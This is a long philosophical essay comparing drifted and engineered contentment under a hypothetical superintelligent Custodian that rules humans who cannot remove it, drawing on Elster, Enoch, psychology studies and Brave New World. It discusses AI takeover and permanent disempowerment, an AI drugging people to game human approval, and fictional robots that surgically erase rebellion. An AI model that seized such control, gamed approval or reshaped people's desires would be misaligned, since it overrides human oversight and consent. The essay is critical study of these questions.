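# Engineered Contentment and Adaptive Preferences under a Superintelligent Custodian

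## Two routes to contentment under a custodian

Engineered contentment is satisfaction that another agent deliberately produces by changing what a person wants instead of what the person has. Philosophers usually discuss it beside a more familiar process, in which people with few options become content by slowly ceasing to want the options they lack. Both processes are harder to judge when the ruler is a Custodian, a superintelligent AI far more capable than any human, which keeps people alive and cared for and which they can neither remove nor resist. The question is whether a Custodian that designs its subjects' desires commits a further wrong against them, beyond that of ruling them.

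The scenario is more than fifty years old. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported a conversation with Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Many of the colleagues Darrach consulted predicted fifteen. Both forecasts failed, but people still repeat what Minsky said would happen after such machines arrived. He thought that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

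Minsky worried more about dependence than about hostile machines. The experts in Darrach's article expected planners to hand the economy, and perhaps military policy, to computers because they would do the work faster and more cheaply. Minsky said that switching off such a system would be like cutting off a country's food supply. A computer that wrote its own programs might also write one that cancelled its ethical instructions, and Darrach notes that there "need be no question of computer malice". The Custodian need not be malicious either, and may wish its people well, as most pet owners do. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that pets are still pets even when their owners are kind.

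*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that a superintelligence with a large enough advantage could secure humanity's survival while giving up very little. The argument depends on the AI caring about people at least enough not to let them die out when saving them requires almost no sacrifice. The essay does not settle what the survivors would want.

Pets show two ways contentment under a custodian could arise. A cat whose owner stops letting it out may cry at the door for a month and then give up. A lapdog descends from animals that breeders chose because they liked sitting on laps. The owner acted on the cat's wants only by shutting the door, whereas breeders selected the dog's.

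### Four terms

A preference is a ranking. Someone who prefers the coast to the mountains ranks living on the coast higher, whether or not they can live there. The standard picture in economics separates this ranking, which reflects people's tastes and needs, from the options that prices and their income allow. A desire is simpler because it is for one thing, but if someone's desire to stay in a place outweighs any desire to leave, that amounts to a preference for staying.

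An adaptive preference is one that changed because an option closed, not because the person learned anything about the option's merits, so it breaks the separation between ranking and menu. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a 1983 book, takes as his model La Fontaine's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and declares them too green. The fox does not notice his preference changing, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, makes this unawareness part of the definition. Elster uses the term character planning for a person who knowingly trains herself to want what is left. Passive drift is the process in which people under constraint adapt without anyone acting on their minds.

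An engineered desire is one that another agent produced by acting on a person's mind or upbringing, perhaps through a drug, a school curriculum, or years of well-aimed conversation. The best-known fictional case is Huxley's *Brave New World*. In *Preference adaptation and human enhancement*, Schermer (2013) describes its people as unable to help wanting what they have. An engineered desire differs in its history from one that drift would have produced, though the two can have exactly the same content.

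A person is dominated when someone else has a power to interfere in their choices that they do not control. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. The power need not be used, so an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics dominates him even if she lets him say what he likes and he never learns that she had the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) treats domination as a complaint against other people, so a storm that ruins someone's choices dominates them only figuratively.

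### What "contentment" can mean

Calling someone contented may mean that she is in a pleasant mood, has what she wants, or approves of her life as a whole when she thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) gives examples that show how these differ. A suffering artist may wholeheartedly affirm a life that feels wretched. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis than before, because he now judges it by fortitude and gratitude, and yet believe that he is worse off. The contented couch potato gets what he wants and enjoys it, but he might not approve of his life if he had to reflect on it. Even if he did, the life might not be a good one, since some philosophers hold that certain things benefit people whatever they feel or want.

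Survey research finds a similar gap between mood and approval. In a large global sample that the encyclopedia cites, household income correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings of their lives, but at only 0.17 with positive feelings and −0.09 with negative ones. Some of the difference may come from how researchers measure each, but so large a gap would be odd if mood and evaluation were the same state. Contentment seems to involve both feeling and evaluation. *Contentment* (2016), a synthesis of religious, philosophical and psychological writing from several traditions, traces it to "perceived completeness", the perception that one's present situation is sufficient and complete.

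The distinction matters because a Custodian could pursue each state by different means, and achieving one would not guarantee the others. Drugs might lift mood, but they might also produce only expressions of happiness. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the example of an AI, trained using human approval, that discovers it can best meet its goal by drugging people so that they express happiness. The AI could meet this goal even if those people did not feel happy.

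A ruler can satisfy people's desires by supplying what they want or by ensuring that they want only what is available. The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* identifies a problem this creates for telling a ruler simply to satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so the instruction gives the ruler no basis for choosing one policy over another.

Approval on reflection depends on the standard people apply, though it looks like a stricter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical country whose citizens report high satisfaction because they would accept anything short of pure agony. People in a second country report dissatisfaction, even though they may have more of what they care about. If a Custodian could persuade people to expect less, it could therefore raise approval without improving anyone's life.

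### Four valleys

The four cases below were invented for this comparison. In each, a few thousand people live in a mountain valley with one pass leading out. They have enough to eat and good medical care, and many of them plan to leave for the coast some day. Then the pass closes permanently. Ten years later, the residents want to stay. They know the pass is closed, and they have learned nothing new about the coast.

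In *custodian drift*, the Custodian closes the pass. It continues to feed and heal the residents and leaves their minds alone, though it could do almost anything to them. For a while people resent the closure and talk about the coast, but they gradually talk about it less. By the tenth year they think of the coast as a damp, crowded place that they wouldn't like.

In *custodian engineering*, the Custodian closes the pass and, the same week, instills in the residents a desire to stay. It can use a compound in the water or any other fast method. The residents never go through the resentful years, because they have the new desire before drift can begin.

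In *natural drift*, a landslide closes the pass. There is no Custodian, and nobody holds uncontrolled power over the residents. Their desires adapt on their own, as they do in custodian drift.

In *the departed engineer*, a landslide again closes the pass, and a visitor who happens to be in the valley uses the Custodian's method once to install the desire to stay. The visitor then dies, the equipment is beyond repair, and no one inherits the skill, so the visitor's power over the residents is permanently gone.

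| Case | What closes the pass | How the desire to stay arises | Who has lasting power over the residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian drift | The Custodian | Drift | The Custodian |
| Custodian engineering | The Custodian | The Custodian installs it | The Custodian |
| Natural drift | A landslide | Drift | No one |
| The departed engineer | A landslide | A visitor installs it once | No one |

Some stipulations rule out other differences between the cases. The desire is equally strong in all four valleys and would last equally well if the pass reopened, although in real life a drifted desire and an installed one might then behave quite differently. Residents have the same moods, reach the same verdicts when they reflect on their lives, and cannot say where the desire came from. The Custodian and the visitor both mean well. In custodian drift, the Custodian closes the pass for an unrelated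 reason, such as keeping people away from its machinery. If it had closed the pass to make them stop wanting the coast, it would have been using drift as a tool, and the line between drift and engineering would blur.

The two routes still differ in one respect, because drift takes time and its early years are unpleasant. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter, reports Elster's view that the fox's kind of adaptation is a reaction to the pain of wanting what one cannot have. Engineering spares people that pain. A defender of the Custodian could reasonably say that the residents would have come to want to stay anyway, and that installing the desire in the first week only saved them some misery. Comparing the valleys at the tenth year leaves out this benefit, but any final judgment should count it in the Custodian's favor.

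The first comparison, between the two Custodian valleys, tests what engineering adds when domination is already present. In both, the same agent shut the pass and holds the same power over everyone inside, so the residents are equally dominated. If the Custodian wrongs its people more gravely in custodian engineering, the difference must come from installing the contentment.

However, Pettit counts manipulating someone's understanding of an option as interference, and the Custodian may be doing that, depending on how it installs the desire. If so, installing the desire is one more use of a power that the residents already had reason to object to. Someone who judges custodian engineering to be worse could then be responding to a distinct wrong or only to a heavier use of the same power, and comparing these two valleys will not show which.

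The second pair of cases, the landslide valleys, removes the ruler to test what engineering adds without lasting domination. In the natural drift case, the residents have had bad luck and nobody is to blame. The departed engineer case adds a single act by someone who is now dead. If its residents have a complaint, it cannot be that they live at someone's mercy, because they no longer do.

The word "lasting" is necessary there because the visitor did have uncontrolled power over the residents on the day of the installation, and philosophers disagree about whether such brief power amounts to domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a mugger. Pettit and his allies hold, roughly, that domination is the unchecked power to interfere, which seems to put the mugger in the same class as the tyrant. Dorothea Gädeke disagrees, arguing that a mugger may have only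 an opportunistic capacity to interfere, and that domination requires a background of unequal social standing. On Pettit's view, the case of the departed engineer involves one day of domination and none after that.

Comparisons across the pairs are rougher than those within them. Custodian drift and natural drift involve the same change of mind, so comparing them shows what difference the Custodian makes when it engineers nothing. But they also differ in two ways at once. In custodian drift, an agent rather than a landslide has confined the residents, and that agent is still there with the power to do more.

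If someone judges custodian engineering worse than custodian drift but finds nothing wrong with what the visitor did, then for that person the extra wrong depends on the Custodian's standing power, and a theory of domination might account for all of it. But if the visitor wronged the residents too, then producing desires in people can be wrong even without a ruler. The open question is then whether, when the engineer is also the ruler, that wrong is separate from what is wrong with being ruled or part of it.

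## How desires drift when options are closed

La Fontaine's fox is almost dying of hunger when he gives up on the grapes, and La Fontaine ends the fable by asking whether it wasn't better to call them too green than to complain. Elster opens *Sour grapes* with the verse, and his account of how desires drift describes what happened to the fox.

The fox wants the grapes, then comes to believe that he can't have them. This belief changes his desire, so a fox who wrongly thought the grapes were out of reach would change in the same way, and a fox who hadn't yet tried to reach them wouldn't change. Getting the grapes would end the pain of wanting them, which LibreTexts describes as cognitive dissonance. Since he can't get them, he ends the pain by thinking less of them, without noticing.

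Colburn notes two further features of drift in Elster's description. People usually come to think less of the closed option rather than more of the ones still open, and the change tends to go further than contentment requires. A valley resident would only need to like the valley slightly more than the coast to be at peace with the closed pass, but drift may leave her unable to hear the coast mentioned without disgust.

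### Learning, planning and resignation

Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes after learning only that they are too high to reach. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that their height is no evidence that they are sour, and at most gives the fox a reason to hope so. A fox who tasted a fallen grape and spat it out would also stop wanting the rest, but he would have some evidence about how they taste. If Elster's fox instead learned that the climb would exhaust him, he could sensibly leave the grapes alone and still think them delicious.

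Character planning is harder to separate from drift, since both begin with the belief that an option has gone and end with wants that fit what remains. Elster thinks planning can be good for a person's autonomy, but according to Colburn he draws the line between the two in three places that don't coincide. First, Elster calls drift a "purely causal process" and planning a conscious strategy, but planning has causes too. Second, he says drift happens behind the person's back, but so do most changes in what people want, such as getting hungry before dinner, and nobody finds those suspect. Third, he says drives shape a person's preferences in drift, while in planning her preferences about her own preferences shape them. Colburn responds with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who wants to have only obedient desires and therefore suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes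 without realizing it. A preference about her preferences changed her, though she planned nothing. Colburn instead distinguishes drift from planning by whether the influence is covert, meaning that it works only while the person is unaware that it explains her preference.

Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), compares the preferences a person ends up with and argues that they are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. Suppose a resident still likes swimming, sea air and busy streets but no longer likes the thought of the coast. She has changed her mind about the coast but kept all the tastes that made her like it. Someone who had planned the change would have worked on those tastes too.

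Resigned people still want what they wanted before. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but part of what women have to put up with. Nussbaum treats this as an adaptive preference. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, replies that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse, but hated it and took it to be a fact of life. A Custodian that counted complaints would have trouble telling a resigned population from a contented one, because both may be quiet.

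### Enoch's comparison test

Enoch offers a way to identify cases in which the preference itself has changed. A teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy wants most of all to compose great music, with philosophy her second choice and law her third. When it becomes clear that she is nowhere near talented enough to be a composer, she goes into philosophy, and with time she comes to prefer it to composing.

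Philosophers often treat people like her as standard examples of adaptive preference, but Enoch asks what she prefers philosophy to. If the answer is law, her preferences haven't changed, since she ranked philosophy above law all along. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, and would do so even supposing she could have been a great composer. Likewise, a fox who leaves to find a worse meal, knowing the grapes are sweet, has changed his plans without changing his preferences.

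The test concerns how she ranks the two careers now, when she imagines both open. It doesn't predict what she would want if someone discovered tomorrow that she had the talent after all. The two preferences can differ, which matters once a closed option reopens.

By this test, much of what looks like contentment in the valley does not count as adaptive preference. A resident who plants an orchard because she will be there for life is making the best of her situation, and so is one who says she wants to stay and means that she prefers staying to dying on the rocks above the pass. Enoch makes a similar point about a woman who becomes a man's third wife in a polygamous Mormon community. She may prefer this to remaining unmarried there, or to leaving and losing everyone she knows, and neither preference need be adaptive. Her preference starts to look adaptive if she would also choose the marriage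 over life in a more equal society that she could freely join. Enoch concludes that clear cases are harder to find than people have assumed, and that any particular one is likely to be controversial.

The residents in custodian drift meet the test, since they would think poorly of the coast even if they could easily go there.

### Five things that can happen to a want

Breakey makes finer distinctions than Elster, identifying five mechanisms by which circumstances change what people want or what they do about it. The table illustrates them with examples from the valley.

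| Mechanism | What a resident might say | Does she still want the coast? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation of the desire | "I'd love to go, but it would be wrong to leave the others." | Yes |
| Resignation | "I'd love to go, but what I want makes no difference." | Yes |
| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting it only made me miserable, so I've stopped." | No |
| Sour grapes | "Nobody could be happy in a place like that." | No |
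| Emotional besmirching | "Don't talk to me about the coast. It stinks of fish." | Yes, underneath |

Hellenistic adaptation is named after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that one has little chance of fulfilling. The person drops the desire because it does her no good, and she need not believe anything false about its object. The fox, by contrast, concludes that the grapes are bad and that nobody would want them, and Breakey thinks this conclusion is what makes him irrational. In emotional besmirching, the person works up scorn for what she can't have and habitually dwells on its defects, but still has the old desire underneath. Breakey suspects that Elster was mostly describing this, because it would explain why the adaptations in his examples involve disparaging the closed option, overshoot, and reverse so quickly.

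Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which spares people disappointment and the discomfort of unmet wants, and makes their happiness depend less on other people's favor. He allows that it may be largely unconscious. This puts him at odds with Elster, who distrusts adjustments a person doesn't notice but accepts deliberate ones. Breakey replies that most real cases fall between the two. Someone who burns a former lover's photographs and tells himself to grow up is deliberately trying to change his desires, though without the systematic discipline of a Stoic.

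This seems right to me as a description of ordinary life, but it makes the drifted contentment in the valley harder to assess.

Two neighbors may both rank the valley first, one because she sensibly gave up a hopeless wish and the other because she convinced herself of something false about the sea.

### Restrictions with and without a way out

Psychologists have long had evidence both that people adapt to restrictions and that they rebel against them. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record much more desirable after learning they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that which response people have depends on whether the restriction is certain.

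They first had 76 undergraduates read that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed the lower limits more favorably (a standardized effect of 0.26, p = .04), and those who thought it was only probable viewed them less favorably (−0.18, p = .06, just short of statistical significance). Both effects appeared among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40) but not among people who seldom drove.

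A law that is certain to pass might look more sensible because nobody seems to oppose it. To rule this out, the researchers gave 258 Americans a text about a ban on using a phone while driving, set either in the United States or in India. They asked participants how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much they would mind being unable to. People who read that a ban was certain in their own country cared less about this freedom than people who read the same about India. If the American ban had even a small chance of failing, they cared more about the freedom. The first result comes close to Elster's fox, because participants placed less value on something they were about to lose.

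In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin's explanation is that fighting a restriction is pointless when it is certain, but wanting the forbidden thing more can motivate someone to fight a restriction that might still fail. Attention matters too. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favorably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, and also when something did but they were mentally taxed.

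Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied how people outside the laboratory respond when a change takes effect. The sample sizes here come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. In San Francisco, 50 residents surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles were more positive about it than 29 surveyed the day before. In Ontario, Laurin surveyed smokers about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, then followed up with 127 of them two days before it began and 121 two days after. Those she reached afterward remembered having smoked less in those places than they had originally told her. The largest study, which Laurin preregistered, followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. In the three days after it, they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative.

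The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new and among those who disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration, though some of the others might have learned something good about him in the meantime. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the shift seemed to be explained by the presidency feeling more real. That explanation is statistical, and because there was only one inauguration, there was no comparison group for whom Trump had not taken office.

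### Adapting to a permanent colostomy

*Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, provides better evidence about permanence. They studied patients at the University of Michigan who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that divert the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. The operation might later be reversed for 41 of the patients and was permanent for 30. They surveyed the patients one week, one month and six months after they left the hospital.

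| Measure | Group | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10) | Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10) | Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The improvement among permanent patients was statistically significant, but the decline among the others was not. Both groups reported similar trouble with symptoms, so exposure to the condition alone can't explain why only one group adapted. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off the painful work of accepting a loss while they think they may not have to, and that the prospect of a better future makes the present look worse.

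The researchers could not randomly assign patients to the two groups. Anatomy mostly decides whether a colostomy is reversible, but patients with permanent colostomies more often had cancer. The researchers adjusted for this, but a small study can't adjust for every difference. The six-month comparison rests on 19 permanent patients and 14 reversible ones. It leaves out 13 others whose colostomies had already been reversed. The 14 were therefore still waiting for reversal, and some may have been unhappy because the wait had gone on longer than they expected. Whiteley, Stanaway and Randall (2026), in *Strategies for learning to live again*, write that little is known about how adaptation differs between temporary and permanent patients.

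These results also don't establish adaptive preference. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on colostomy patients who become happier than they had expected but would still rather live without the bag. Their mood and satisfaction have adapted, but they fail the comparison test. The same may be true of the Michigan patients, since Smith and colleagues measured how patients felt about their lives, not how they ranked life with a colostomy against life without one.

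### From a speed limit to a permanent ruler

Together, the studies make it plausible that people who believe a rule is permanent will grow to mind it less than people who think it might end. Laurin and colleagues similarly suggest that citizens rationalize what a regime does while it seems permanent, and may turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. A Custodian that nobody can remove would be about as permanent as a regime can get, and its subjects might never see another one fall.

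But the pass may not stay closed if the Custodian closed it. Unlike a landslide, the Custodian can be pleaded with and could reopen the pass at any time, and the residents know this. If even a small chance of escape keeps desire alive, people in custodian drift might go on wanting the coast longer than people in natural drift. The Custodian could shorten this period by convincing them that it will never change its mind. This would be honest if true, but it would still speed up the loss of a desire, without any drug or conditioning.

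The extrapolation is weak in several places. A ban on using a phone while driving takes away little, and the text participants read gave them a good reason for it by describing the dangers. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize a restriction that was too sudden or abhorrent, such as the American government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from now on. Their participants responded within minutes and Laurin's within days, while the valley residents have ten years. Permanence doesn't seem strictly necessary either, because Americans warmed to a president whose term would last four years. Colostomy patients face a lasting and serious change, but nobody imposed it on them, so they had no ruler to resent or forgive.

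People may also adapt to losing particular options without adapting to losing control over their lives. Breakey notes that people who find that nothing they do makes any difference tend to become helpless and resigned. He takes this as a hint that some control over one's life is a need, which does not adjust to what is available. If he is right, the residents might truly stop wanting the coast and still never become content with having a Custodian.

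### If the pass reopens

If the pass reopens after ten years, what the residents do depends on which of Breakey's mechanisms was at work. Someone who had besmirched the coast could drop her scorn within the week and admit that she had always wanted to go. Breakey expects the same of a person whose lost lover or missed promotion suddenly becomes available. A resigned resident also still has her desire, but she may need to learn that acting on it now makes a difference. Vasanti eventually left her husband, and Nussbaum reports that she came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity and spent much of her time helping other battered women go to the police. A resident who believes that nobody could be happy on the coast could correct that belief by visiting, but the belief gives her little reason to go. After a real Hellenistic adaptation, a resident may have no hidden desire to recover.

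The four valleys example assumes that residents would still want to stay after the reopening, so they can't merely be disparaging the coast because it is closed to them. Real populations probably include both people who are doing that and people whose desire to stay would last, and the experiments provide little evidence about the proportions. Laurin and colleagues showed that people value a freedom more when they have a chance of keeping it, but their participants had not spent years getting used to its absence. Nobody in the Michigan study spent months adapting to a permanent colostomy and then learned that it was reversible.

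The residents stopped wanting to go to the coast because they couldn't, and now they can, so they have reason to reconsider. They may still decide to stay. After ten years, a resident may have children at the valley school and a mother too frail to travel, and Enoch says difficulties of this kind can make staying reasonable even for someone who likes the coast better. She may also examine her preference for the valley and decide to keep it. Breakey borrows the philosopher Donald Bruckner's idea that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, however she first came by it.

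None of this gives the Custodian a reason to have kept the pass closed. Elster observes that the fox thinks the grapes are sour because he expects to go without them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by citing his preferences. The same problem arises if the Custodian cites ten years without a request to leave. Breakey would respect a resident's own decision to stay, but he denies that such preferences are a good basis for deciding what opportunities other people should have. A child born in the valley never had to give up the coast, and her parents' acceptance of the closed pass does not justify closing it to her.

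## Producing desires by conditioning, drugs and brain stimulation

An engineer of desires has to choose what people will want and find a method that makes them want it, whereas nobody chooses the outcome when desires drift. In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagined a World State that uses several such methods on every citizen, starting before birth. Its people grow in bottles at state hatcheries, which sort them into castes from Alphas at the top to Epsilons, who do the simplest work. The director of the London hatchery tells students that the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do".

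The state adopted these methods after violence failed. An earlier government had required everyone to consume a yearly quota of goods, and so many people refused that its forces machine-gunned eight hundred of them in a London suburb. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, explains that the rulers then turned to conditioning, which is slower than force but much surer.

### Four techniques in *Brave New World*

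| Technique | Stage of life | What it mainly changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of embryos | Before birth | Capacities, and some bodily likes and dislikes | Epsilon embryos get too little oxygen |
| Noise and electric shocks | Infancy | Desires | Delta babies learn to dread books and flowers |
| Lessons during sleep | Childhood | Beliefs and attitudes | Beta children hear that Epsilons are stupid |
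| Soma, a drug | Adulthood, as needed | Mood | A gram relieves gloom |

Hatchery workers slow the pumps that feed lower-caste embryos, and the lack of oxygen damages first the brain and then the skeleton. This takes away the abilities an Epsilon would need to do or even imagine anything other than menial work, but it doesn't make him want to do that work. Other embryos get treatments that come closer to producing desires. Future tropical laborers pass through hot and cool tunnels, with painful X-rays in the cool ones, and come out with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers, who will often work upside down, get plenty of blood substitute when inverted and too little when upright, so they grow up happiest standing on their heads.

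Damaging a person's capacities leaves some desires intact. In *Brave New World*, an Epsilon who runs an elevator reaches the roof, sees the sun, and cries "Roof!" in rapture. Then a loudspeaker orders him down and he goes. He seems to love sunlight as much as anyone could, but he can't plan how to get more of it.

The shocks work directly on desire. Nurses set eight-month-old Delta babies in front of roses and picture books, and the babies crawl happily toward them. Once the babies touch them, the head nurse sets off sirens and then electrifies the floor. The next time the babies see a rose, they scream. After about two hundred sessions the aversion is permanent. Huxley had a real precedent. In 1920 the American psychologists John Watson and Rosalie Rayner made a baby known as Little Albert afraid of a white rat by striking a steel bar behind him whenever he reached for it. They reported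 that his fear spread to a rabbit and a dog, which they had never paired with the noise. Albert was only one child, and his reactions were inconsistent, so the experiment is weak evidence that conditioning could work as reliably as it does in the Delta nursery.

One of the students understands why Deltas should avoid books but not why they should hate flowers. The director explains that the state once conditioned the lower castes to love nature, so that they would pay for transport to the countryside. They did, but they bought nothing else, because they could enjoy the flowers for free. Planners therefore conditioned Deltas to hate the countryside but love country sports that require elaborate equipment, so they still travel and also buy manufactured goods. The original conditioning had produced the intended desire, but the planners misjudged what people would do to satisfy it. A Custodian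 could make the same mistake with a desire to stay in a valley.

Sleep lessons also failed at first. Early experimenters tried to teach facts, and one boy could recite a sentence about the Nile being Africa's longest river but burst into tears when asked which river was the longest. The state switched to attitudes, which people can absorb without understanding. Beta children hear one lesson on social class 120 times a session, three sessions a week for thirty months, or roughly 47,000 times. They hear that black, the color Epsilons wear, is ugly, that Alphas work much harder than Betas, and that Epsilons are too stupid to read, which is true because the hatchery starved them of oxygen.

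These lessons sometimes teach people what they should want without making them want it. Lenina, a young woman at the hatchery, admits that she hasn't felt keen on promiscuity lately. Her friend reminds her that "every one belongs to every one else", and Lenina repeats the proverb and promises to make the effort. Her admirer Bernard Marx, a specialist in sleep-teaching, knows that children hear the proverb 62,400 times, and he finds it idiotic. Sleep lessons may therefore be partly what Colburn calls a covert influence. But Bernard's knowledge has only partly freed him. He is short, and because the lessons have left everyone with a faint prejudice in favor of size, he feels humiliated whenever he is at eye level with a Delta.

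Soma relieves whatever unhappiness the earlier techniques fail to prevent. It produces euphoria and pleasant hallucinations without a hangover, and Bernard's colleagues offer him a gram whenever he looks glum. It doesn't obviously change anyone's lasting desires. A valley resident on soma might still prefer the coast but feel fine about not being there.

### Hens that mind crowding less

Animal breeding is a real counterpart to the treatment of embryos. Hens with a mutation that leaves them blind seem less disturbed by crowding and less inclined to peck each other than sighted hens. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson used this to pose what he called the "blind chicken problem". If farmers are going to keep hens in crowded barns anyway, breeding blind ones might reduce suffering, yet most people find the idea repugnant.

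Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who wrote widely on farm animals, thought it wrong to frustrate an animal's nature but not wrong in itself to change that nature, provided the altered animals were no worse off than the stock they came from. He would still have preferred to improve the barns. A critic can reply that blind hens fail this condition because they lose whatever they would have enjoyed or done by sight. A defender can answer that breeding doesn't take sight from any particular hen. It brings a different hen into existence, and she may suffer less in that barn than a sighted hen would have.

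The blind hen may do well compared with a sighted hen in the same barn, but the farmer also decides how crowded the barn is, so she could instead be compared with a hen in a less crowded one. Similarly, the Custodian itself closes the pass and then relieves the residents of their longing for the coast. Unlike the breeder, it also can't say that it made no one worse off than they were before, because its residents already exist.

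Breeding hens to be blind also doesn't necessarily make them like crowding. It removes part of their ability to notice what would have upset them, which is closer to depriving Epsilon embryos of oxygen in *Brave New World* than to giving Delta infants electric shocks.

### Machines that treat the unhappy

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) starts with adults who already have their own desires. Robots called humanoids, all controlled by one brain on a distant planet, arrive in a small town and offer free help. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They conclude that driving is too dangerous for humans and that nobody needs to run a business anymore. One tells Underhill, who sells older robots, that the humanoids have already eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets.

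Much of that involves removing work and danger, but some people object to the protection. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts that the humanoids operate on these people's brains to remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled. They operate on Sledge, the scientist who invented them and has spent decades trying to stop them. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* notes that the humanoids then attribute his old beliefs to a brain tumor. Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids*, adds a drug called euphoride, which makes unhappy people forgetful and content.

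The World State conditions people from infancy to want what it chooses, whereas the humanoids surgically remove the desires they don't want people to have. Removal may be easier, because a surgeon can take away a patient's urge to resist without deciding what the patient should want instead. Erasing memories as well removes the patient's best evidence that anything has changed, and telling him he had a tumor gives him a false explanation for whatever he still suspects.

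At the end of the story, Underhill sees what has happened to Sledge and hastily assures the humanoids that he is very happy. He is lying to avoid the operation. If a ruler is known to treat unhappy people, many of them will falsely claim to be happy, and the ruler will find it harder to learn whether the treatment works.

### Mill on rearing willing subjects

John Stuart Mill thought men had long used nothing more than education and money to produce desires in women. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he takes up the objection that men's rule over women differs from other tyrannies because women accept it. Mill first denies that all women do, noting that many thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. He adds that the law discouraged wives from complaining of violence by returning them to the power of the men who had beaten them. He then explains why many women might sincerely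 accept the arrangement. Other masters relied on fear to keep slaves obedient, but men wanted affection from the women closest to them, so each wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one".

In Mill's account, girls learn from their earliest years that the ideal woman submits to others and lives for them. A wife depends on her husband for every pleasure and privilege, and can usually gain social standing only through him. Being attractive to men therefore becomes the main aim of a girl's upbringing, and men have taught women that meekness is a large part of being attractive. Mill thinks that if every young serf had grown up hoping above all for a lord's personal affection, and had been shut off from every interest that didn't center on him, nearly everyone would by now think the difference between serfs and lords was a fact of nature.

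The education of women that Mill describes falls somewhere between drift and engineering. He writes that men "turned the whole force of education" to their purpose, which suggests design, but no group of men drew up a plan, and mothers and governesses did much of the teaching. A girl who noticed that meekness was rewarded might also have cultivated it herself, which would make her partly a character planner.

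Mill's evidence is historical and his psychology is mostly inference, since nobody had surveyed women's wishes. He admits that no one can know how many women silently hoped for more. Still, thousands of women petitioned for the vote, even though their conditioning began in infancy, lasted for life and was backed by law, religion and money. *Brave New World* mostly leaves out this kind of resistance. Mill also warns that subjects who have begun to object will at first complain only of how their rulers use power, not of the power itself. A Custodian that received only small complaints therefore couldn't conclude that people consented to its power.

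### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

Deep brain stimulation has produced at least one very specific new preference, though by accident. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Drugs and therapy hadn't helped him enough. In December 2006 surgeons implanted battery-powered electrodes to send electrical pulses to his nucleus accumbens, a brain region central to reward. Within six months, with the help of behavioral therapy, his score on a standard 40-point symptom scale had fallen from 33 to 8, and he had begun calling himself "Mr. B. II".

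Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best, followed by the Beatles and some Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the surgery he heard Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. But whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favorites.

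This is a real change of preference by Enoch's comparison test, because the patient still had his Rolling Stones records and ranked Cash above them. His old taste returned each time the power failed, which is better evidence that the stimulation caused the change than a before-and-after comparison would be, since people's tastes can change for many reasons after a major illness lifts. But there was only one patient, and the doctors didn't switch the device on and off in a blinded test.

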